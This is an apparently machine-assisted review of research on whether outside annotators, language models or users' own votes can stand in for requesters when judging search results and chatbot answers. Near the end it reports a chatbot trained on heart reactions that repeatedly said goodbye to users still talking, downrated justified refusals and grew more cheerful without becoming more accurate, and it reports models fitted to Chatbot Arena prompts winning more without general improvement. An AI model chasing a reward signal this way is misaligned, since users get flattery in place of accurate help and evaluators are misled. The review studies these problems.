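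In her slides for *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees reports similar results with different topics, measures and groups of assessors. She says that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor and means little alone, and that test collections are for comparing systems. On this view, disagreement between assessors matters only if it changes which system scores higher.

Two features of the study limit what it implies about requesters. The topic's author was an assessor who wrote the topic for the test and usually had no use for the documents, much like a contractor who judges answers to their own prompts. The other assessors also had more to go on than an outsider usually does. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the TREC topics in Voorhees's study averaged about 3 words in the title, 20 in the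 description and 65 in the narrative, which sets out what counts as relevant. Voorhees showed that outsiders can stand in for the author when the author has written down what they want, but a typical search query or chatbot prompt comes with no such explanation.

### Topic originators, experts and people who were neither

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, separated two advantages that a topic's author may have: knowing what they meant and knowing the subject. "Gold" judges had created the topics and were experts in the task, "silver" judges were experts who had not created the topics, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor topic creators.

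Agreement among the three groups was low. Replacing one group's judgments with another's changed the search systems' scores and rankings in small but consistent ways. Chouldechova and Mease note that gold judges agreed more with silver judges than with bronze ones, so subject knowledge partly makes up for not being the person who asked.

The paper's conclusion exists in two versions. According to the abstract on Microsoft's website, bronze judges "may not be able to substitute for topic and task experts", because the relative performance of the systems changed. According to the abstract in NIST's record, which lists Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008) as the authors, bronze judges may be able to substitute "with some caution". In both abstracts, the changes are small and gold judges are preferable. The researchers seem to have been unsure how much the small changes mattered, which depends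 on how close the competing systems are.

Later research found that outsiders differ a good deal among themselves. Sakai, Tao and colleagues, in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), wrote 50 search topics that reflected their own interests and judged the results themselves. Two groups of outsiders, five students at Waseda University in Japan and five professional labellers from a Chinese company, judged the same 10,333 pairs of topics and documents. Both groups saw a one-sentence description of what the topic's owner wanted.

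The researchers then used each group's judgments to rank 18 sets of search results from four teams, and compared the rankings on the 25 topics for which everyone had seen the documents in the same kind of order. On nDCG, a common measure of ranking quality, the professionals' ranking had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.74 with the owners' ranking, compared with 0.49 for the students'. The professionals were also closer to the owners on the other three measures. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, since there were few systems and topics.

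The professionals averaged 41 seconds between judgments, the students 21 and the owners 26. Sakai and colleagues think the professionals were more experienced, and more motivated because they had a reputation to maintain with their employer. The researchers conclude that the quality of the outsiders may matter more than whether the judge is an owner. But even the professionals ordered about 13% of the pairs of systems differently from the owners.

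Owners also made mistakes. On these 25 topics, they looked again at 218 documents that they had marked as not relevant but both outsiders had accepted, with at least one outsider rating each document highly relevant. The owners decided that almost half were relevant after all. These documents were the most likely to reveal owners' mistakes, and they make up only 6% of those the owners had rejected. The owners also knew during the second look that two other people had disagreed with them. Still, an owner who judges hundreds of documents will miss some that fit their own request, and Sakai and colleagues recommend adding motivated outsiders if the budget allows.

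*A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (Wakeling, Halvey and Villa, 2016) favours outside assessors more clearly. It used real information needs, and Sakai and colleagues report that it found high agreement between the searchers and outside assessors. The study was small, with 600 judgments by searchers, or 15 documents per topic.

### When both findings can hold

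In Google's study, people who had issued the queries judged results better than people who had not, yet Voorhees found that swapping assessors had little effect on the ranking of systems. Both results can hold if people who did not issue the queries usually prefer the same system as those who did, but less consistently.

Suppose searchers give one change to a search engine an average score of +0.10 and another +0.05. Outsiders are less sure what the searchers wanted, so their averages are 30% lower, at +0.07 and +0.035. Both groups rank the two changes in the same order, but outsiders need 1/0.7², or about twice as many judgments to show that either change is an improvement. Chouldechova and Mease measured this increase in the number of judgments needed. If there are enough judgments, or the systems differ enough, the outsiders' lower averages don't affect the ranking, which is what Voorhees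 examined.

Suppose a third change helps people whose needs are not apparent from the query, but shows fewer results that look good to a stranger. Owners might score it 0 on average and outsiders −0.10. Outsiders would then rank it too far below the other two, and might reject a harmless change. Adding more outsiders would only confirm the mistake, as in the spreadsheet example. Experiment 6 may have been such a case.

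The choice of judge should therefore matter least when systems differ in ways anyone can see, and most when they differ in how well they serve needs the query leaves out. TREC's method favours the first case because it defines relevance as being on the topic, which outsiders can judge quite well from a written description. Usefulness to the searcher is harder for them to judge, as Siro and colleagues found when crowdworkers rated film recommendations.

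Comparisons of chatbot answers are closer to Google's situation, because both answers are usually on topic, the prompt rarely comes with a statement of what the requester needs, and the differences between good models are often small. Developers also use the labels to train reward models, as well as to rank systems. In Voorhees's study, assessors' disagreements largely cancelled out over 48 topics because they didn't consistently favour one system. A reward model has to learn which answer is better for a particular kind of prompt, so a misreading that outsiders share does not cancel out. A stable ranking of systems is therefore weak evidence that outsiders' labels are good enough for training.

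### How guesses about intent produce disagreement

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's test on a newer collection, TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. Its 43 queries came from Bing's logs and had no descriptions or narratives. Eight academics who study search re-judged the documents on a four-level scale, with two assigned to each query.

The researchers asked these assessors to write down what they thought each searcher wanted. One query was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One assessor imagined a sibling of someone with cerebral palsy, who wanted to know how the condition would affect them. The other imagined a medical reader who knew the terms and needed only the link between the two conditions, and this assessor rejected nearly every document. Agreement on this query was barely above chance (kappa = 0.06). Another query, "dog day afternoon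 meaning", could refer to the phrase or to the film of that name.

The overall ranking of systems still held up, with a τ of 0.897 between the original and new judgments. The figure reported for Voorhees's study is 0.938, although Parry and colleagues list it as 0.890. Individual systems moved more, especially those that ranked results with language models or with smaller models trained to imitate them, and GPT-4o fell significantly in some comparisons. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers, by using the same collection repeatedly, have fitted their systems to the original assessors' opinions. The best systems already scored an nDCG between 0.78 and 0.80, close to the roughly 0.81 that assessors' own judgments reached when scored as if they were a search system. Above that level, a higher score may mean that a system matches one assessor's reading of a query more closely rather than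 that it serves searchers better.

Nobody in this study had issued the queries, so the stable ranking shows that one group of outsiders can replace another, but not whether either group understood the searchers. Kazai, Yilmaz and colleagues (2013) addressed that question in *User Intent and Assessor Disagreement in Web Search Evaluation* by comparing assessors' judgments with the preferences implied by users' clicks. Trained judges agreed with one another and with users more often than crowdworkers did, but judges who agreed with one another did not always agree with users. Crowdworkers came close to the trained judges when they compared two results side by side instead of rating each result alone. Kazai and colleagues think seeing two results made the workers more aware of the different things a searcher might have meant.

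Clicks are an imperfect measure of the searcher's opinion, since people also click on a result because it is near the top or has an attractive title. The finding is still relevant to screening tests such as OpenAI's for InstructGPT, which selected contractors partly by their agreement with the researchers.

### Language models as assessors at Bing

In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), who worked on Bing at Microsoft, treated careful feedback from real searchers as the correct answer and looked for instructions that would make an LLM judge agree with it as often as possible. Microsoft then used language models to label search results on a large scale. The models matched the searchers' labels better than hired assessors did, at a fraction of the cost, and search systems trained on the models' labels improved noticeably.

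Even paraphrasing the instructions affected the models' accuracy. A developer therefore needs labels from real searchers to find out which wording works, and has to check again after changing the model or the instructions. Searchers' labels can improve a model's guesses about what people who type a certain kind of query usually want, but they don't give it the context of an individual search.

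## How well can an outsider guess which chatbot answer the requester prefers?

A direct test is to show the requester and outsiders the same two answers and count how often their choices match. Chouldechova and Mease did roughly this with search results, but hardly anyone has done it with chatbots. Much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as guessing how a person answered a survey, rated a film or felt about a conversation. Requesters don't always make the same choice twice, so an outsider's score should be compared with a realistic limit, not with perfect agreement.

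### How often requesters agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. The researchers studied whether people prefer answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants used a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to list 100 of their recent queries and summarise their background and preferences. They also added events from the past month. For each query, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with access to some of this material and one without. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, or said the two were about the same.

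Participants judged answers to their own queries, which makes them requesters. But the queries came from old chats, so some of the needs behind them had probably passed, and the researchers paid participants for their judgments.

Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They chose an answer again in 34 of 46 pairs (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 79%.

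An outsider could in principle do better than 68%. Suppose each requester has a settled preference, and any one label matches it 80% of the time. Two labels from the same requester then agree 68% of the time, because both match the preference 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). An outsider who always knew the settled preference would match 80% of the requester's labels, and one who made mistakes as often as the requester would match 68%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. It assumes that people neither remembered their first choice nor changed their minds within the three days.

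### Experts and Chatbot Arena's voters

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the website's votes with experts' judgments of the same answers. The experts chose the same answer as the voter in 72.8% to 83.1% of comparisons. They agreed with each other 79.4% of the time in one set of comparisons and 89.8% in the other.

Chiang and colleagues were testing the voters, so they treated the experts as the standard and attributed the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If the voter is the standard instead, the same figures mean that a careful outsider picks the requester's choice roughly three times in four. Voters who knew something the experts didn't would also have produced a gap, and we can't tell them from careless voters by agreement rates alone.

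*VisionArena* (2024) describes a similar check on a site where people chat with models about images. Three PhD students judged 100 comparisons that users had voted on. With ties excluded, the students agreed with the users 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%.

A rough calculation shows how much missing context a gap of this size could conceal. Let a be the rate at which outsiders agree with one another, and let q be the share of comparisons in which the requester knows something that reverses the better answer. If requesters slip as often as outsiders, they agree with an outsider at a rate of

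$$(1-q)\,a + q\,(1-a) = a - q\,(2a-1)$$

In the spreadsheet example, where q was 40% and outsiders agreed 75% of the time, requesters and outsiders would agree only 55% of the time. The VisionArena figures imply a q of about 0.05/0.54, or 9%. The true q is lower if voters are more careless than the students and higher if they are more careful. With a sample of 100 comparisons, the gap could also be zero or twice as large.

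Even a precise estimate would apply only to people like the site's visitors. Some of those visitors type riddles to test the models, and they have little private context that an outsider would lack.

### Does it help to know more about the person?

Several studies gave outsiders extra information about the person whose choice they had to predict. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) showed thirty crowd workers written profiles of survey respondents, listing age, education, religion, income, political party and a few other details. The workers guessed which of two answers each respondent had given. The questions came from a Pew Research panel of Americans, and three workers judged each of 300 items. GPT-4 did the same task. Dong and colleagues also asked language models to predict which chatbot answers participants in PRISM had preferred, but no crowd workers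 took part in that test.

In *Standing in Your Shoes* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021), sixteen film watchers each rated 15 films they had seen and wrote a sentence about each one. They then rated more films that six recommendation systems had picked for them. Nineteen outside assessors read a watcher's earlier ratings and comments and predicted how that person would rate the new films.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model, GPT-5.2, as the outsider. The model received the query, both answers and the stored facts about the participant, and predicted which answer the participant chose. The researchers scored it only on the 291 pairs where the participant had a strong preference.

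| Study | What the outsider predicted | Outsider | Correct | Without any insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Answer to a survey question | Majority of three crowd workers | 63% (190 of 300) | 50% |
| Dong and colleagues | Answer to a survey question | GPT-4 | 62% (187 of 300) | 50% |
| Dong and colleagues | Preferred chatbot answer (PRISM) | GPT-4 | 73% | 50% |
| Lu and colleagues | Whether the person liked a film | One assessor | 62% | About 50% |
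| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Preferred chatbot answer | GPT-5.2 | 58% | 55% |

The last column gives the accuracy of random guessing, except in the bottom row, where it gives the accuracy of always choosing the answer without stored facts (55%).

Survey questions are a weak substitute for chatbot answers. They contain no task, and neither option is more accurate or easier to follow, so an outsider can't rely on an idea of quality that most people share. This makes survey responses harder to predict than a choice between two chatbot answers. They are easier to predict in another way, because a person's party and ideology affect their responses to many survey questions but not whether they want a long explanation or a short formula. The 63% is therefore weak evidence of how well crowd workers would predict preferences between chatbot answers.

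The PRISM test comes closer, and it suggests that the profile contributed little. An LLM judge with no profile still predicted 68.5% of the participants' choices, so about four-fifths of the gain over chance came from the prompt and the answers. Dong and colleagues explain that one answer was often so much better that almost anyone would have chosen it. They had also removed refusals and pairs that participants scored within 10 points on a 100-point scale, which left comparisons with a fairly clear winner.

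Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. GPT-4 was right on 90% of the 120 PRISM pairs where its stated certainty was above 80%, and on 70% of the rest. In the survey test, it was right on 79% of the 48 items where it was highly confident, while the crowd workers were right on 71% of the 42 items where they were highly confident.

Lu and colleagues gave their assessors much more specific information than a profile, but the assessors did only moderately well. On the five-point scale they matched the watcher's rating 33% of the time and came within one point 78% of the time. They overestimated how much watchers would like the films, and their largest errors were on films the watcher disliked. Taking the majority vote of three assessors raised accuracy at predicting like or dislike from 62% to 64%. Pooling helped about as little in the survey test, where a single crowd worker was right 60%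 of the time.

The assessors were much better at ranking recommendation systems than at predicting individual ratings. Lu and colleagues ranked the systems once with the watchers' own ratings and once with the assessors' predictions. Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, depending on the measure. The usual method in this field, which uses films the watcher has already seen, gave a τ between 0.20 and 0.50. This resembles Voorhees's finding for search, but the study had only 16 watchers and at most six systems.

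Extra information can also mislead an outsider. GPT-5.2 chose the answer that used stored facts in 67% of pairs, while the participants chose it in 45%. GPT-5.2 seems to have favored personal answers whether or not the person wanted them. Participants liked these answers least when the researchers had told the chatbot to use personal facts wherever possible, choosing them in 35% of comparisons and the plain answer in 49%. Skywork-Reward-V2, an openly available reward model, correctly predicted participants' choices 53% of the time with the stored facts and 59% without them.

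The researchers had better results when they learned from other people's choices. They described each pair of answers with 12 features, such as length, number of headings and whether the answer made unjustified assumptions about the person, and fitted weights to the participants' strong preferences. This model predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it had not learned from. Headings and length had the largest weights, and the model favoured more of both. Participants repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time, so the researchers present the model's accuracy as near the limit. If the limit for strong preferences is nearer 85%, as the calculation above suggests, the model still failed to capture a good deal of what participants wanted.

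These pairs were atypical because an LLM judge had picked the 15 queries per person, out of 100, for which the stored facts changed the answer most. With most everyday queries, there would probably be less for an outsider to misjudge.

### Judging how satisfied someone was, or what they felt

Researchers also ask outsiders how satisfied a user was with a whole conversation. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), 40 hired annotators read dialogues between users and a system and rated the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5. The resulting "user satisfaction" labels are the annotators' guesses.

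Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, compared outsiders' guesses to users' own ratings. For 45 days, 51 people at a Chinese university brought their own questions to a chat system whose replies came from human helpers with access to search engines. Users rated each conversation afterwards on a five-point scale. Three outsiders then read each of the 1,131 dialogues in full, tried to put themselves in the user's place, and rated it too.

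When all three outsiders gave the same rating, the user's rating matched theirs in 62% of dialogues. This rose to 91% once the researchers merged "satisfied" with "highly satisfied". The 91% may be high partly because many users were satisfied, so a guess of "satisfied" would usually be right. When two outsiders agreed and one differed, the user's rating matched the majority in 48% of dialogues, the lone dissenter in 37% and neither in 15%. Even on a scale of satisfied or not, users agreed with the dissenter in over a third of the split cases. A developer who keeps only the majority label would discard the correct one in those cases.

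Outsiders also agreed with each other much more after discussing their differences. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, rose from −0.13 for their original ratings of whole dialogues to 0.96 after the discussion. No user took part who could have told them whether their shared view was correct.

It is easier for an outsider to guess a user's rating of a single reply than of a conversation. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people tried to complete 30 tasks with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They rated each reply separately for half of the tasks and the whole interaction so far for the other half. Three annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the users' ratings for single replies and 0.36 for the interaction so far, where the annotators barely agreed with one another. The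 researchers had chosen the tasks, so an annotator could often see from the exchange what the user was trying to do. The correlations might well be lower for real requests.

*Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024) describes an earlier project on telephone enquiries about bus times, in which researchers built an automatic rating system from three annotators' ratings of interaction quality. The system's ratings correlated highly with the annotators' ratings but not with users' reported satisfaction. A reward model trained only on hired annotators' labels could likewise predict the annotators' preferences but not those of the people who asked.

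Emotions are further from chatbot answers, but one study offers an unusually clean comparison between outsiders' guesses and users' own labels. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 US social media users to upload their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions, if any, each expressed. Six hired annotators and five language models tried to identify the author's emotions in each of the 729 posts. Three annotators shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

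Annotators who resembled the post's author found 29% of the emotions the author had marked, averaged over the categories, and 38% of the emotions they named were correct. For annotators who differed from the author, the figures were 24% and 36%. Language models found 50%, and 38% of the emotions they named were correct. They did better than people on most emotions, but not on grief, sadness and curiosity. Choosing annotators who resemble the requester thus helps a little, but no group identified more than half of the emotions the author had marked.

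### Which prompts outsiders judge well

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, look most closely at how outsiders' judgments change when a prompt includes one person's own requirements. They studied how people informally try out models on their own tasks. Of the 51 volunteers they surveyed, mostly technical users, 92% said they judged answers by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by how well an answer fitted their way of working. An outsider can often check correctness but cannot directly see how someone works.

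The researchers then asked six graduate students to compare coding answers on behalf of a described person, either a novice who values detailed explanations or an advanced developer who wants concise, technical ones. Some tasks came word for word from a standard set of programming problems, and others had been rewritten to include the person's requirements. Pairs of students chose the same answer 94% of the time on the original tasks but 40% of the time on the rewritten ones, which is no better than chance for these ratings.

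The rewritten set contained only eight tasks, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. But the students' comments offer a plausible explanation. The students found the work exhausting, skimmed longer answers, and struggled to tell whether an answer met technical preferences they didn't share or fully understand. Hired annotators who judge specialists' prompts face the same difficulty, usually with less information about the requester.

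The 94% also comes from comparisons that were easier than average, because the researchers had removed long answers and kept only tasks where at least two LLM judges agreed on the winner. And since the researchers invented both the novice and the developer, agreement between students can't show that either student was right about what a real novice or developer would choose.

Some qualities were harder to judge than others, even on the original tasks. The students agreed 98% of the time on which answer's tone and style suited the person, but only 49% of the time on which was clearer and 43% on which required less mental effort. In many of these disagreements, only one student called a tie. An explanation's clarity depends on what its reader already understands, and a one-paragraph description of a novice leaves most of that out.

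For tasks that a chatbot carries out on a computer, the best available evidence comes from a simulated requester. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a language model played the requester and received a full statement of what that person needed. Two people rated 990 results without seeing the statement, and another language model rated them from outside the conversation. The simulated requester's ratings separated successes from failures better than the outside ratings did. Its advantage came from the information it received, since it had no preferences or stake of its own. A real person might check the work less thoroughly.

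No study described here had hired annotators, working under a developer's usual instructions, judge the same pairs of answers that requesters had judged while they still needed the answer. The uncertainty is largest for personal advice, specialist work and long conversations, where context matters most and a person's reasons are hardest to write into a profile. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 821 usable pairs of answers to their own queries. Hired annotators could judge the same pairs with and without the stored facts, if the participants agreed to let strangers read them.

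## Can users' own votes on answers replace hired labels?

A hired annotator has to guess what the person who asked would choose, but developers and researchers can also collect explicit feedback by asking that person to vote. Some products occasionally show two answers and ask which is better, some put thumbs buttons under a single answer, and public voting sites let people enter their own prompts and compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters know what they needed and are usually unpaid, but nobody checks how carefully they read.

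### Two answers inside a product

ChatGPT usually returns one answer to a prompt, but occasionally it shows two with the question "Which response do you prefer?" and the user clicks one. Google's *Feedback policies* describe a similar feature in AI Studio.

A click is an ordinary preference label, which doesn't record how strong the preference was, the reason for it, or whether either answer was useful. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user complained about pairs of answers that were practically the same apart from a capital letter at the start, and pairs where both answers were wrong but the user still had to choose. Training treats a click on the first kind of pair as a preference, even though the choice is random. A click on the second kind marks the less bad answer as better without recording that both were wrong.

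### Thumbs under one answer

A thumbs rating records one answer, the conversation around it, and a yes or no. There is no second answer to compare it with, so developers usually train a model to predict the chance that an answer will get a positive rating. People also use the buttons differently. A generous user may press thumbs-up for any answer that works, while a strict user may almost never press it. This difference cancels out in a comparison because the same person judges both answers, but in thumbs data it looks like a difference in answer quality.

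Most users never vote on answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart, a one-tap reaction, on about 0.1% of its messages. In their training data, they treat messages without a heart as negative examples, including any that the user liked but didn't react to.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still send a thumbs rating, and doing so shares the entire conversation. The developer therefore sees any context the user typed earlier, but not what the user left out.

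### Public voting sites

Chatbot Arena collects a vote in five steps.

1. A visitor types any prompt.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B".
3. The visitor can keep chatting with both models until one seems better.
4. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad".
5. The site reveals the models' names.

Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote, and Chiang and colleagues also filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker. The last two voting options solve the problem that annoyed the ChatGPT user. But visitors cannot choose the models, and the site changes how often each one appears as developers add and retire models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a paper on rising standards among voters, describes this arrangement. If standards rise, more "both are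 bad" votes could reflect higher expectations instead of worse answers.

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each, and the conversations averaged 1.3 turns. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the latest public release, which contains 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. The release includes the conversations, their language and the type of task, but not what the visitor wanted the answer for.

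Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Copilot Arena, a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that collects programmers' votes during their own work. Like ordinary autocomplete, it suggests how the code might continue, but it shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other.

The extension shows a programmer two suggestions, one above the other. Pressing tab accepts the top one and shift+tab the bottom one, and either key counts as a vote. A programmer who likes neither keeps typing. The extension waits until both suggestions are ready and randomises which goes on top, so that speed and position don't favour one model.

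These voters are true requesters, since the code they accept goes into their own project. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, or about one for every 390 suggestions. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, and users voted less often when suggestions took longer to appear. The researchers always log the file type, the lengths of the code and suggestions, the waiting time and a user ID, but they collect the code itself only if the user's privacy settings allow it. A vote doesn't show whether the accepted code stayed in the project, and Chi and colleagues leave that measurement to future work.

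The setting affects which models win. The ranking of ten models had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three standard coding benchmarks.

| Design | What the user does | What the record contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison mode | Clicks the better of two answers | The prompt, both answers, the choice | Strength of the preference, whether either answer was good |
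| Thumbs buttons | Rates one answer | The conversation, the answer, up or down | Any alternative answer, the views of people who didn't click |
| Chatbot Arena | Brings a prompt and votes between two unnamed models | The conversation, both answers, one of four votes | The visitor's purpose, whether they used the answer |
| Copilot Arena | Accepts one of two code suggestions | The choice, waiting time and lengths; the code only with permission | The reason, whether the code survived |

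### Checking voters whom nobody supervises

Companies can screen hired annotators, give them questions with known answers, or ask them for the same label twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that these checks don't work well with users, who choose their own prompts and have no obligation to judge anything again. Experts can't review every vote either, because nearly every prompt is different.

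Voting sites rely on cruder checks. Chiang and colleagues compare each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flag visitors whose pattern is improbable. They tested the method on 25 ordinary visitors and 25 who had entered junk, such as "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the 25 junk voters and wrongly flagged one ordinary visitor.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar site and discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. This and some further filtering removed 394 of 1,685 votes. They also mixed in comparisons where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102 such tests. These tests catch people who don't read at all, but not those who skim two plausible answers and pick the one that looks more thorough.

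### Cai and Li's test of attentiveness

Cai and Li propose a way to identify careless voters without knowing the right answer to any prompt. Developers often draw both answers from the same model. Cai and Li instead take one from a stronger model, A, and one from a weaker model, B. A careful voter should choose A more often than B, and someone who clicks at random will choose each about half the time. Their formula is

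$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here μ is A's average win rate, the share of comparisons A would win if the whole population voted carefully. The voter's attentiveness, η, runs from 0 (guessing) to 1 (full attention). If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive voter picks A 70% of the time, a voter with η = 0.5 picks it 60%, and a guesser picks it 50%.

Suppose a voter must be either fully attentive or a guesser, and both are equally likely at the start. The voter chooses A in 28 of 40 comparisons. This result is more probable for an attentive voter than for a guesser by a factor of

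$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.5}\right)^{28} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)^{12} \approx 27$$

The odds that the voter is attentive are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. With 20 of 40 votes for A, the factor is about 0.03 and the probability falls to 3%.

The method needs a long record for each person. Someone who has voted five times and chosen A every time reaches only 84%. Chatbot Arena's visitors had cast fewer than three votes each on average by January 2024, and Copilot Arena's users averaged about seven.

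In practice a developer doesn't know what share of voters is attentive. Cai and Li estimate it with expectation maximization, which uses the current estimate of the share to calculate how likely each voter is to be attentive, averages those probabilities to update the share, and repeats. Suppose three voters choose A in 28, 28 and 20 of their 40 votes, and the procedure starts from a share of 50%. The probabilities are 96%, 96% and 3%, which average 65%. Repeating the calculation from 65% gives 67%, where the estimate settles. The full method also estimates how attentive the attentive and careless groups are. Cai and Li proved that it reaches the right answer with enough voters and votes, provided that A's win rate is known and is the same for everyone.

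### Why the filter can discard unusual requesters

Votes alone can't separate a voter's attentiveness from the win rate. A voter with full attention and a win rate of 0.6 chooses A 60% of the time (0.5 + 1 × 0.1), and so does a voter with attentiveness 0.2 and a win rate of 1.0 (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5). More votes don't help, because both voters choose A at the same rate.

Cai and Li therefore bring in outside information. The developer can set a limit on how much better A could plausibly be, or ask engineers or language experts to label a few dozen comparisons and estimate the win rate from those. An estimate from the experts' labels describes what outsiders prefer rather than what users prefer.

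Because the filter assumes that everyone has the same win rate, ranking voters by attentiveness gives the same order as ranking them by how often they chose A, provided they have all cast the same number of votes. The filter therefore keeps people who agree with the population about which model is better, whether or not they read carefully.

This test can mistake careful requesters for inattentive ones, as the spreadsheet example shows. Suppose model A always writes the explained answer and model B the short formula. Novices, 60% of the users, choose A 85% of the time, and experts choose B 85% of the time, so A's average win rate is 57%. Over 40 such comparisons, a typical novice votes for A 34 times and a typical expert 6 times. Both are equally careful, but the test assigns the novice a 97% chance of being attentive and the expert about 1%. A developer who used it to remove inattentive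 voters would lose nearly all the experts. The remaining labels would favour A 85% of the time, the same as the outsiders' labels, so asking requesters would no longer have any benefit.

Cai and Li acknowledge that users may differ in this way and suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. That would protect the experts if their prompts or voting records identified them as a separate group, but it wouldn't protect someone whose needs are only occasionally unusual.

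### Simulated voters

Cai and Li tested the method only on simulated voters. In most experiments they created 400 users with 50 labels each. An attentive vote went to the answer that an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward, scored higher, and a careless vote was random. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, once on all the labels and once on labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive.

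Filtering helped in all four main comparisons, raising the win rate by one to six percentage points. Depending on the data, the model trained on all the labels beat the untrained one 58% to 67% of the time, and the model trained on filtered labels beat it 64% to 73% of the time. When both answers came from the same model, A's win rate was 50% and filtering made no difference. A developer who uses the method therefore has to show some users answers from a model it knows to be worse.

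In the simulation, the same reward model determined every attentive voter's preferences, so disagreement could come only from carelessness. The experiment shows that the filter can find people who click at random, but it could not show whether the filter also removes careful people with different needs.

### What happened when Meta trained on heart reactions

Published experiments mostly compare training with users' votes to training without them, so they show what the votes add but not whether they would do better than the same number of hired labels. The largest experiment used Meta's live chatbot. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs because hearts best predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

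They trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, to predict whether an answer would get one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models at once. The helpfulness and safety models were trained mainly on expert annotators' comparisons and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Users' reactions therefore supplemented hired labels rather than replacing them.

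In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate at which users gave hearts rose by 9.7% at the moderate weight and 28% at the high one. Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% interval for the moderate version's increase is about 1% to 19%. It treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

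The gains came with drawbacks. Scores from the helpfulness model fell by 4% at the low weight and 16% at the high weight. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% and 2.8%, because people often leave a heart as they end a chat, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. At the high weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still talking. The heart model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, which people rarely reward, and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues found that the training mostly made the tone more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

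The heart model worked better as a forecast. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the heart rate in live tests. Developers can use such a model to check whether users will react less warmly to a new version, but they need other tests to tell whether the new version is more accurate.

### What Chatbot Arena data did for a model's scores

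In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies can gain an advantage on Chatbot Arena by training on its data. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. They fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model three times, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena comparisons. Then they compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

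| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the kind of prompts found on Arena without becoming better in general. Part of the reason may be that users repeat one another's prompts. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were submitted again word for word the next month.

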